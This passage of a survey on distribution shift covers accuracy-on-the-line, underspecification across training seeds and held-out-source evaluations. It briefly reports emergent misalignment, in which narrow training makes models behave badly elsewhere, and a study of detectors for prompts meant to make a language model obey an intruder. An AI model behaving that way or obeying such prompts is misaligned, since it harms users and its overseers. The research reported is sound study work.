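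| Camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models stayed on the same line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the new one when their settings were changed, their training was stopped early, or they were trained on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. More CIFAR-10 training data therefore improved accuracy on the new images by about as much as the gain on the original test set would suggest. The satellite image models also followed a line, even though Miller and colleagues scored each model on the world region where it did worst.

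The tightest fits mostly come from the mildest changes. For example, the satellite test images are newer than the training images but come from the same regions. Of the rows in the table, the camera traps come closest to a test on real field data from a new source, since no test camera contributed to training, and they give the loosest fits. Some of that scatter is measurement error, because the score is macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, so rare animals with few photographs make it noisy. In one subset of these models with comparable settings, the error bars of all but one touched the line.

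R² also depends on how much the models' held-out scores vary. Suppose that scores on the new data scatter around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 2 points. R² is 0.98 among models whose held-out scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but 0.20 among strong candidates with a standard deviation of 1 point, even though the scatter is the same. If two models' held-out scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one has a 64% chance of also scoring higher on the new data. With a ten-point difference, it would be almost certain to. A high R² across methods as different as nearest neighbours and transformers is therefore weak support for choosing the first-place model on a leaderboard over the second-place one.

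### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception is Camelyon17-WILDS, which is also the case most like a hospital buying software. Models decide whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on held-out data from the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The R² between the two accuracies was 0.40.

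Miller and colleagues tried several ways of restoring the line:

| Change | R² |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Average each model over ten training runs | 0.39 |
| Pretrain on ImageNet | 0.05 |
| Stop training when accuracy on home validation data peaks, then average | 0.77 |
| Vary colours during training to imitate other hospitals' stains | 0.77 |
| Vary colours and average over ten runs | 0.95 |

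The colour treatment also raised average accuracy at the new hospital. Its effects suggest that much of the spread came from differences in how the models handled stain colour, which the home data left largely unconstrained. But the treatment required knowing in advance that stains would differ. It also produced only models with high home accuracy, so it's unclear whether weaker models would follow the same line.

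Some of the scatter may come from the test set. Camelyon17-WILDS contains many thousands of patches, but they come from only 50 slides, ten of them from the new hospital. Miller and colleagues imitated this by building CIFAR test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a few originals. The fit was very poor with one or two originals per class and much better with hundreds. Building the training set this way worsened the fit far less, and R² was still 0.89 with only two originals per class. Ten slides from a single new hospital may therefore give a scattered plot even if the underlying relation is fairly regular.

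Duplicates across the training and home test sets can also break the linear trend. An older version of the camera-trap benchmark assigned photographs to these sets at random. Cameras fire in bursts, so near-copies of the same photograph ended up in both. With that split, fine-tuned models had similarly high home scores but varied widely on new cameras, which made the line almost vertical. Splitting by date instead restored much of the trend, even though the new-camera test worked the same way in both versions. A random split that leaks near-copies therefore hides differences between models as well as inflating their scores.

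The strength of the linear relationship between models' accuracy on original and artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs depended on the type of corruption. R² was 0.990 for fog but 0.44 for random noise added independently to each pixel. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as real photographs, R² rose to 0.93, as their Gaussian model predicts.

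### Effective robustness

A reliable line can serve as a baseline for claims about robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second does slightly better on the new data, but it had a ten-point head start. To separate the two effects, they define effective robustness as

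ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(home accuracy of f)

where β is the new accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with that home score. The ImageNet line of Recht and colleagues predicts 68.6% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 80% at home. If the model reached 71%, its effective robustness would be 2.4 points.

A model can have a high ρ without being useful. If we replace a random half of the answers from the wide residual network in the CIFAR-10 table with random guesses among the ten classes, its accuracy falls to about 53% on the original test set and 50% on the new images. If ordinary models still lose 0.45 probit units at this lower accuracy, the line predicts only 35% on the new images, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of over 14 points. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on the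 new data when a technique is applied to it. A worthwhile technique should improve both measures.

They applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Changing the architecture made models more accurate but barely moved them off the line. Training against adversarial examples, which are images slightly altered to fool a model, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of neighbouring video frames. Relative robustness on that test was −8.5 points, so these models lost less accuracy than expected but were still less accurate on the frames than models without the training. Models that were robust to artificial damage such as blur or noise were often not robust to naturally different photographs.

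The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections. On the tests from differently collected datasets, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. Quantity alone was not enough, since one network trained on 300 million Google images had 1.1 points and another trained on the same images had −0.23.

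### What pretraining does to the line

Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pretraining depended on the task. Networks trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were more accurate on both old and new data, but their results fell on the same line as those of networks without pretraining. On the camera-trap images, the results of pretrained networks fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with unfamiliar camera positions but not with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

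Researchers can also use a model on a task without training it on that task's data, which they call zero-shot use. Networks trained on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 photographs this way because ImageNet has classes for the same objects. Their training gives them no advantage on the original CIFAR-10 test over a rebuilt one. Their accuracy was still lower on the rebuilt test, but the drop was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. So part of the usual drop comes from training on data from the original source, and part from the new images being harder for current methods.

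CLIP, trained on captioned web images, was also somewhat above the CIFAR-10 line. It showed no clear advantage on satellite images when only its last layer was trained on them, perhaps because they are much rarer on the web than images of ordinary objects. Miller and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and colleagues in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness as fine-tuning continued. A developer who fine-tunes until accuracy on the original test set peaks may therefore lose some of the benefit of pretraining.

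### When a higher home score goes with a lower new one

Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on many datasets and tested each on related new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe four patterns in these results. For some pairs of datasets, models with higher held-out scores tended to score higher on the new data. For others, models had similar held-out scores but very different scores on the new data. When the new data differed severely from the original data, all models did badly on it, whatever their held-out scores. Some plots showed no clear pattern. Wenzel and colleagues reported no cases where scores on the new data tended to fall as held-out scores rose.

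Teney and colleagues suspected that this resulted from which models people compare. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer ten times for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly all ten groups, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as home accuracy rose. However, home accuracy varied little, and some of the trends are visible only in enlarged plots.

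To get a wider variety of models, Teney and colleagues trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time, with a penalty for relying on the same features. The pattern was much clearer in these models. As accuracy on held-out data from the original source rose, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell, so the model that did best on the original source was not the best one for the new hospital. When the researchers plotted all ten groups of their ordinary models together, keeping only models with ten passes of training, the falling trends were no longer visible and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found.

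They then tested five more datasets using common training methods, without the diversity penalty. In four, models with higher accuracy on data from the original source tended to have lower accuracy on new data, to varying degrees. These four included Waterbirds, an artificial benchmark in which models can use the background to guess the type of bird, and WildTime-arXiv, which classifies research papers as the literature changes over the years. In both, choosing when to stop training by accuracy on the original source meant missing the version of the model that did best on new data.

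These results show that the trade-off occurs in practice, but they are less useful for choosing a model. Many of the models with lower home scores were also worse at the new hospital, so a developer can't pick a less accurate model and expect it to do better on new data. Finding the models that do better takes labelled data from a new source. The Camelyon17 evidence also comes from only ten slides at one new hospital.

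Shortcuts are one cause of a negative correlation between accuracy on old and new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with many nuisance features (inputs irrelevant to the task) can also be enough to make the correlation negative. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on the new source under such conditions. Cleaner labels may therefore improve a model's accuracy on new sources as well as on the original test set.

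Results on tabular data, such as hospital records or census returns, are also mixed. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found a broadly linear trend between accuracy on old and new data across the tasks of their TableShift benchmark. In the five tabular datasets of their WhyShift benchmark, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the most common change was in the relation between inputs and labels. They warned that patterns seen under milder shifts can fail when this relation changes. That would fit the theory, in which data from the original source cannot reveal such a change.

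### Subsets that run the other way

Salaudeen and colleagues found their exceptions to the line with a method called OODSelect, which searches the new test set for examples on which models with higher home accuracy tend to do worse. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the home source and recorded which new examples each model got right. An optimiser then gave every example a weight between 0 and 1, adjusting the weights to make the correlation between home accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as negative as possible, while a penalty held the selection to a chosen size. They repeated the search at many sizes. The table gives the largest selection for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

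| New-source data | Examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a fifth dataset | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Photographs from another camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
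| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The X-rays are the only dataset where the selection contains more than half of the new data. Models' accuracy on X-rays from the original source had a correlation of +0.85 with their accuracy on all the new X-rays, but −0.99 with their accuracy on a selection of 30,000 of them.

Selecting examples to produce a negative correlation does not guarantee finding one, although the procedure looks circular. If stronger models got right everything that weaker ones did, as in the idealised case behind Mania and Sra's account, no selection could put a weaker model ahead. At the other extreme, suppose that a 90% model and an 80% model make their mistakes independently on 1,000 images. The weaker model will be right and the stronger one wrong on about 80 of them. Selecting exactly those 80 gives the stronger model a score of 0% and the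 weaker one 100%, but this reversal is due to chance. Another two models with the same accuracies and independent mistakes would score around 90% and 80% on the same images.

Salaudeen and colleagues used this difference as their main safeguard. They searched with 60% of the models, tuned the search with another 20%, and calculated the reported correlations from the remaining 20%. Because similar networks might share accidental mistakes, they also ran a version that kept each family of architectures on only one side of the split. The reversal on the X-rays was weaker but still present. Random selections of the same size still showed the positive correlation. The selected X-rays also had almost the same share of healthy patients as the full set (39% against 38%), so the search had not simply selected one class.

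Another control used the images that models most often got wrong, where the correlation was mostly close to zero. Salaudeen and colleagues take this as evidence that their subsets are not just hard or mislabelled images. The control is weaker than it looks, because an image that every model gets wrong can't distinguish better models from worse ones, so the very hardest images automatically give a correlation near zero. Mislabelled images can also produce a genuine reversal, including in held-out models, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. For the X-rays, moderately large sets of the hardest images did give negative correlations, down to −0.44. The five X-ray datasets follow different annotation guidelines, so some of the reversal may come from labelling conventions rather than shortcuts.

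The result for hospital 5 is also uncertain. The ordinary correlation on its 60,000 selected patches was −0.62, but the rank correlation, which ignores how far apart the scores are, was +0.28. A few unusual models probably account for the negative correlation, and the order of most models did not reverse. The two measures agree on the X-rays.

Tests on held-out models show that a reversal extends to other models, but the search for the subset and the final result use the same images. A hospital therefore learns that buying the model with the higher home score is worse for some of its patients, but not which ones. Medical records give only a hint of who they are. A category of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all of them, a difference far too small to identify the subset. The preprint describes accuracy on the line as "often an artifact" of pooling different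 kinds of examples. The published abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues says only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better because there was almost no reversal on the sketches.

### Current vision models

Nearly all the models in these studies learned their task from one benchmark's training set. Current vision-language models, which handle images and text together, learn from enormous mixed collections, so their home source is hard to identify. When Salaudeen and colleagues gave such models the same tasks without further training, the reversal disappeared from the reversed subsets, and correlations between home accuracy and accuracy on the selected images ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers caution against taking this as evidence of robustness. Both sets of images may be new to these models, or the models may have seen both during training, since many of the benchmarks are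 public. In either case, plotting accuracy on one set against accuracy on the other no longer compares an old source with a new one.

These models also seem to fail differently on unfamiliar images than on merely difficult ones. *OODBench* (2026) compared large vision-language models' failures on images outside their usual distribution with their failures on hard images from COCO, a standard photograph collection. Failure patterns on repeated samples of hard images correlated with the baseline at above 0.9, while the pattern on the unfamiliar images correlated at −0.65. This suggests that a difficult test from the same source would be a poor substitute for images from elsewhere.

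Small differences in held-out accuracy are also a weak basis for choosing a model. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks and measured how closely their step-by-step answers followed what was visible. In every pair of models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, the one whose steps followed the images more closely lost 4–7% less on new data. Across all 24 results, this measure had a correlation of 0.83 with how well performance held up. Each model contributes three of those results, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be.

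## Controlled experiments on models with equal held-out scores

Large comparisons pool models that differ in design, size and training data, so it is hard to say why two of them perform differently on new data. Controlled experiments remove most of those differences. In some, researchers train many copies of one model, check that the copies score equally on the held-out test, and then test them on other data. In others, they keep the models the same and change the test data in known ways.

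### Copies that differ only in random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with an epidemic. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from the first weeks determine this difference, but not β or D separately. If the rate is 0.1, for example, a model with β = 0.3 and D = 5 fits the counts, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. The two models would score equally on days held out from those early weeks, but the first predicts that 6% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and the second predicts 30%.

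D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. The two-clue shortcut described earlier is a different problem, because the most accurate rule on the original source was wrong elsewhere, so every well-trained model would learn it. Under underspecification, a model that works on a new source and one that fails there can have the same held-out score, and some arbitrary detail of training determines which one the developer gets. In principle, the developer could choose the first without giving up held-out accuracy.

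D'Amour and colleagues looked for such cases by retraining image classifiers with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's random starting values and the order of its training examples. They then ran the copies on stress tests, which probe a chosen weakness or a change in conditions. One set of copies used ResNet-50, a standard network, and the other used BiT, a larger network already trained on a huge image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

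| Test | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

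Accuracy among ResNet-50 copies varies more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on the held-out test. If the scores follow a bell curve, most copies score between 15% and 25% on the pixelated pictures. But all of them lose more than 50 points, so the seed explains only a small part of the drop. On ObjectNet, the copies have almost the same accuracy and differ mainly in which pictures they get right. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same classes, although models that are wrong more often can also disagree more often.

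The copies' ImageNet scores barely predicted their scores on the altered pictures. This is to be expected, because the ImageNet scores differed by no more than random error would produce. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) shows how large this noise can be, using 1,000 training runs of a small language model on one task. The standard deviation of the error rate across runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. The runs in the top 15% on validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. In a seed experiment, the evidence for underspecification is therefore the spread of scores on the new data, provided that it exceeds what chance would produce with a test set of that size.

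D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tested them on a type of camera absent from training. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, by more than the new camera's smaller sample (287 against 3,712) would explain (p = 0.007). Two copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. Their similar test on skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation seemed to exceed sampling noise for only one type (p = 0.03).

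Underspecification also occurs in models much simpler than neural networks, such as genetic risk scores, which are weighted sums of genetic variants. Many variants occur together so often that a developer can swap one for another with little effect on held-out performance. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such scores to predict pressure inside the eye, using data from British participants in UK Biobank. The scores performed about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on "non-British" participants. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135. The score built with a standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than the others on the British group but no better on the non-British group.

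In the kidney injury experiment, researchers trained 15 models on hospital records, then altered the test data by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between models, which shows that the models relied on hospital routines to different degrees. A version trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test. This supports the claim that a developer can sometimes remove an unstable clue without lowering held-out performance, though the researchers describe the result as preliminary.

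### One hundred copies of a language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a much larger performance gap between models with equal held-out scores. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting values of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

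On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Of the 9,815 sentence pairs, all the copies got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic test for shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence implies anything made from its own words. That assumption fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy scored only 16 percentage points above chance.

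The copies would probably differ by less than this range on a new source. HANS has six main categories, and results were reasonably consistent on five of them. The swapped sentences are one of five subcategories within the sixth. If such pairs made up 2% of the text at a new source, a 66-point difference on them would change overall accuracy by 1.3 points. The result matters more to someone who needs the model for exactly those sentences, because they could not foresee the difference from the average score or the agreement between copies.

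D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, which they pretrained five times, fine-tuning each pretrained model 20 times. The 100 resulting models again scored within about a point of one another on the standard test, but their scores varied more on stress tests. The pretraining seed also affected the results, so a developer who fine-tunes one public model many times sees only some of the possible outcomes. Held-out accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.07 with accuracy on HANS and about 0.4 with accuracy on misspelled text.

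Copies of the same model can reach distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on McCoy and colleagues' copies, in which those that handled word overlap and those that failed lay in separate basins of the loss landscape (regions of low training error with higher error between them). The training data influence how often copies diverge. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), models could solve a grammar task by following sentence structure or by looking at the nearest relevant word. Accuracy on familiar data was the same across seeds. With some mixtures of training sentences, the models settled on one rule, but with intermediate mixtures, results on new data varied from seed to seed.

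### The same commands, split in different ways

Researchers can also keep the task fixed and change only which examples they hold out. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) did this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice and walk left" that a model must translate into a series of actions. A small grammar generates every command, so the labelling rule never changes. Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent network designs, usually five times each.

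| What the test commands require | Best design's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" inside longer commands, after training on it only alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" inside longer commands, after training on it only alone | 1.2% |

On the random split, a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. "Turn left" was easy because commands such as "walk left" also produce a left turn, so that action appeared in many contexts in the training data. The jump action appeared only as the output for the single word "jump". When Lake and Baroni added a few longer commands containing "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose to 38% with 8 such commands and 88% with 32.

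The ranking of the networks also changed. The design that did best overall scored 99.7% on the random split but 13.8% on longer sequences, where a smaller network with a different design scored 20.8%. A researcher who chose a network by its random-split score would have missed the better one for long commands, though both did poorly on them.

Results on SCAN show that a model can score almost perfectly on held-out data and still fail almost totally on other data that follow the same rule. They do not show that neural networks in general must fail this way. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a recurrent design with substantially better results on the "jump" split. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes further splits that confirmed the original failure. It also describes convolutional networks that did better but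 still made unsystematic errors. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that even success on SCAN would not necessarily demonstrate strong generalization.

### Four distances from the training data

Lu, Schormann and colleagues (2019), in *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks*, applied the idea to real images. Their dataset, COOS-7, contains 132,209 images of single mouse cells, and a classifier must tell which of seven fluorescent proteins each cell carries. The cells grew in plates, which are trays with 384 small wells. Lu and colleagues used 41,456 images for training and divided the rest into four tests:

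- Test 1 has 10,364 random images from the training plates.
- Test 2 has 17,021 images from the same plates but other wells.
- Test 3 has 32,596 images from plates grown on other days, in most classes months later.
- Test 4 has 30,772 images from a plate for each class grown on another day and photographed with another microscope at a collaborating institution.

One of the 25 classifiers tested is DeepLoc, a neural network trained on the labelled cells. The others use features from DeepLoc, hand-designed measures of texture, PCI (a network trained on the training images without labels) or VGG16 (a network trained on ImageNet photographs). Where a box has three figures, they are the percentage error rates for nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a random forest using those features. The error rates weight all seven classes equally.

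| Features | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLoc, whole network | 1.2 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| DeepLoc, last layer | 1.3 / 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.5 / 1.4 / 1.4 | 6.9 / 7.7 / 6.8 | 4.7 / 4.1 / 5.0 |
| Texture | 11.8 / 6.8 / 7.3 | 11.2 / 6.5 / 7.1 | 17.6 / 12.0 / 16.4 | 25.6 / 12.1 / 17.1 |
| PCI, layer 3 | 2.4 / 1.4 / 2.1 | 2.7 / 1.7 / 2.2 | 8.9 / 9.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 7.4 / 8.6 |
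| PCI, layer 4 | 2.4 / 1.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 1.9 / 2.7 | 10.1 / 8.7 / 10.7 | 7.8 / 6.0 / 7.5 |
| PCI, layer 5 | 2.7 / 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.9 / 2.6 / 2.7 | 12.1 / 11.4 / 10.8 | 8.9 / 5.7 / 7.4 |
| VGG16, layer 3_3 | 7.9 / 6.6 / 9.5 | 8.2 / 6.9 / 9.2 | 12.4 / 11.3 / 15.9 | 10.0 / 9.3 / 10.9 |
| VGG16, layer 4_1 | 7.3 / 4.2 / 7.5 | 7.6 / 4.1 / 7.3 | 9.3 / 8.2 / 11.3 | 8.4 / 6.7 / 7.8 |
| VGG16, layer 4_2 | 7.8 / 3.9 / 7.4 | 7.8 / 3.9 / 7.5 | 9.1 / 8.0 / 10.2 | 8.4 / 6.8 / 8.4 |

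Holding out whole wells makes almost no difference, but testing on a new day multiplies DeepLoc's error by six. A developer who split by well and saw no drop might wrongly conclude that the classifier was robust. For most classifiers, images from a different microscope are no harder than images from a different day. However, Test 4 has only one plate per class and changes both the microscope and the day, so it can't isolate the microscope's effect.

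Test 1 predicts the classifiers' ranking on Test 3, which uses images from another day, better than it predicts their error rates. DeepLoc is best on every test, and the rank correlation between Test 1 and Test 3 across all 25 classifiers is about 0.7. But the nine PCI classifiers lose nearly all of their advantage over the nine VGG16 classifiers on Test 3. The average errors are 2.2% for PCI and 6.9% for VGG16 on Test 1, and 10.3% and 10.6% on Test 3, where the best VGG16 classifier beats the best PCI one.

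One of the seven classes accounts for more than four fifths of DeepLoc's error on Test 4, which the averages don't show. DeepLoc recognised only 68% of cells in that class, the early endosome (a small compartment inside the cell), down from 99% on Test 1. It recognised at least 97% in each of the other six. On Test 3, the network mostly confused early endosomes with the endoplasmic reticulum, and on Test 4 with the Golgi apparatus. Lu and colleagues conclude that passing a test on one new dataset may not be enough to call a model robust. They had chosen clean images of visibly distinct proteins, so the drops did not come from ambiguous examples.

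### Changing plates, stains and cells separately

In COOS-7, images from a later day can differ in cells, lighting and contrast at once. *Out-of-distribution evaluations of channel agnostic masked autoencoders in fluorescence microscopy* (2025) separates more of these changes. The task is to identify which chemical compound a cell has received. The researchers held out five of 25 plates, 60 of 302 compounds and two of five fluorescent stains while training an image model called Campfire. They then froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its features for each task. For comparison, they did the same with a model trained only on ordinary photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

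| Task | Stains | Campfire, known plates | Campfire, new plates | Photograph model, known plates | Photograph model, new plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 known compounds | Known | 46.0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 32.2 |
| 9 known compounds | New | 44.0 | 35.3 | 45.7 | 35.6 |
| 60 new compounds | Known | 22.9 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| 60 new compounds | New | 20.6 | 19.9 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

On new plates, Campfire's score fell by 8.5 points for the known compounds but only 0.9 for the new ones. New stains seem to lower its score by about 2 points. However, the photograph model did better with the new stains, though all the stains were equally unfamiliar to it, so the new stains probably carry more information about the compounds. Campfire's small loss therefore understates the effect of unfamiliar stains. On the known compounds, Campfire led the photograph model by 4 to 5 points with familiar stains,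 but this lead disappeared with the new ones.

To test the models on a new cell type, the researchers adapted both to images of macrophages, a type of immune cell. Campfire separated treated from untreated cells better than the photograph model did. But the macrophages came from a different screen with different treatments, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of cell type. The experiment as a whole tests whether a model's features are useful under new conditions. It does not test how a finished classifier performs under those conditions, because each simple classifier learned from labelled examples of the compounds and stains in its task.

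### How often seeds matter in large pretrained models

All these experiments show that models with equal held-out scores can perform differently on data from a new source. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because researchers tend to choose tests on which they expect problems. The experiments can also understate the frequency, because, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, varying only the random seed explores few of the models that could reach the same held-out score. Replications with larger pretrained models give mixed results.

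Some studies find little variation between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on common benchmarks was similar across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both had sudden spikes in training error, which a developer could notice without new data. Agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of cases it was 0.16 or more.

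Larger models may vary less from one training run to the next. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not, and the share of successful runs grew with model size. They also reset the last layers of Qwen2.5 language models to random values and retrained each model 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model never learned to answer in the right format, while all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as guessing or better. Because the questions were part of the training mix, this second experiment measures how reliably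 models learn a skill, and is only indirect evidence of how they would do on data from a new source.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training seeds of a speech recogniser built on a language model. Their word error rates were within 0.04 points of one another on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the collection used for training. On Common Voice, a different collection, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on LibriSpeech did worst. Six seeds are too few to show that the order usually reverses, but they show that models with nearly equal held-out scores can perform very differently on data from a new source.

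Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, show the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged in their scores on new data. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer from 16 more than half the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also found that ten reward models built on one Gemma model assigned substantially different scores to the same answers.

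Evidence is more divided on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. It emerged late, after performance on the narrow task had almost stopped improving, so two versions of a model with nearly the same score on that task could behave differently elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a search for training schedules that would give better broad behaviour at the same or lower training loss, which found no strong examples. This suggests that changing the details of training is not always an easy way to find such alternatives.

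## Studies that hold out whole hospitals, sensors or datasets

The most direct way to measure how much a held-out test overstates performance on a new source is to test the same method on the same task with two different data splits. The first split divides the pooled data from several sources at random, and the second holds out whole sources. If the amount of training data is also the same, the difference between the two scores comes from the change of source.

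### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues made this comparison with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

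The network could raise its score on X-rays from the two training hospitals by recognizing which hospital each came from. Pneumonia was almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the National Institutes of Health, so ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays. Zech and colleagues then drew subsets of the training data that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the training hospitals. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the score rose on X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

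The X-rays came from the same two hospitals each time, so the hospitals were presumably just as easy to tell apart. Recognising the source therefore inflates a held-out score only when the source also helps to predict the label.

Networks trained on only one of the two hospitals did worse at the other, but not significantly worse in Indiana. The Indiana result is weak evidence of stability because Indiana supplied only about 40 X-rays with pneumonia. The pooled network's 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

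### Datasets that contain only one class

The label is easiest to guess from the source when every example in a dataset has the same label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied classifiers that flag malicious prompts, inputs meant to make a language model do something harmful or obey an intruder. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 17 public datasets, after two similar ones were merged. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones.

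Suppose a program recognised every dataset and always answered with that dataset's more common label. It would be right about 90% of the time on a random split of this collection, without having learned anything about what makes a prompt malicious. It could only guess on a dataset it had never seen.

Fomin's classifiers are simple linear models that read the internal activations of a language model. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in random cross-validation, which splits the data randomly into parts and tests on each part after training on the others. Its AUC was 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. Classifiers built on three other language models scored 0.998 or 0.999 in random cross-validation, but 0.829, 0.845 and 0.920 with datasets held out. Random cross-validation therefore did not show that the classifiers' AUCs differed by up to 0.09 on new datasets.

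Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy for each one:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out | Gap in points |
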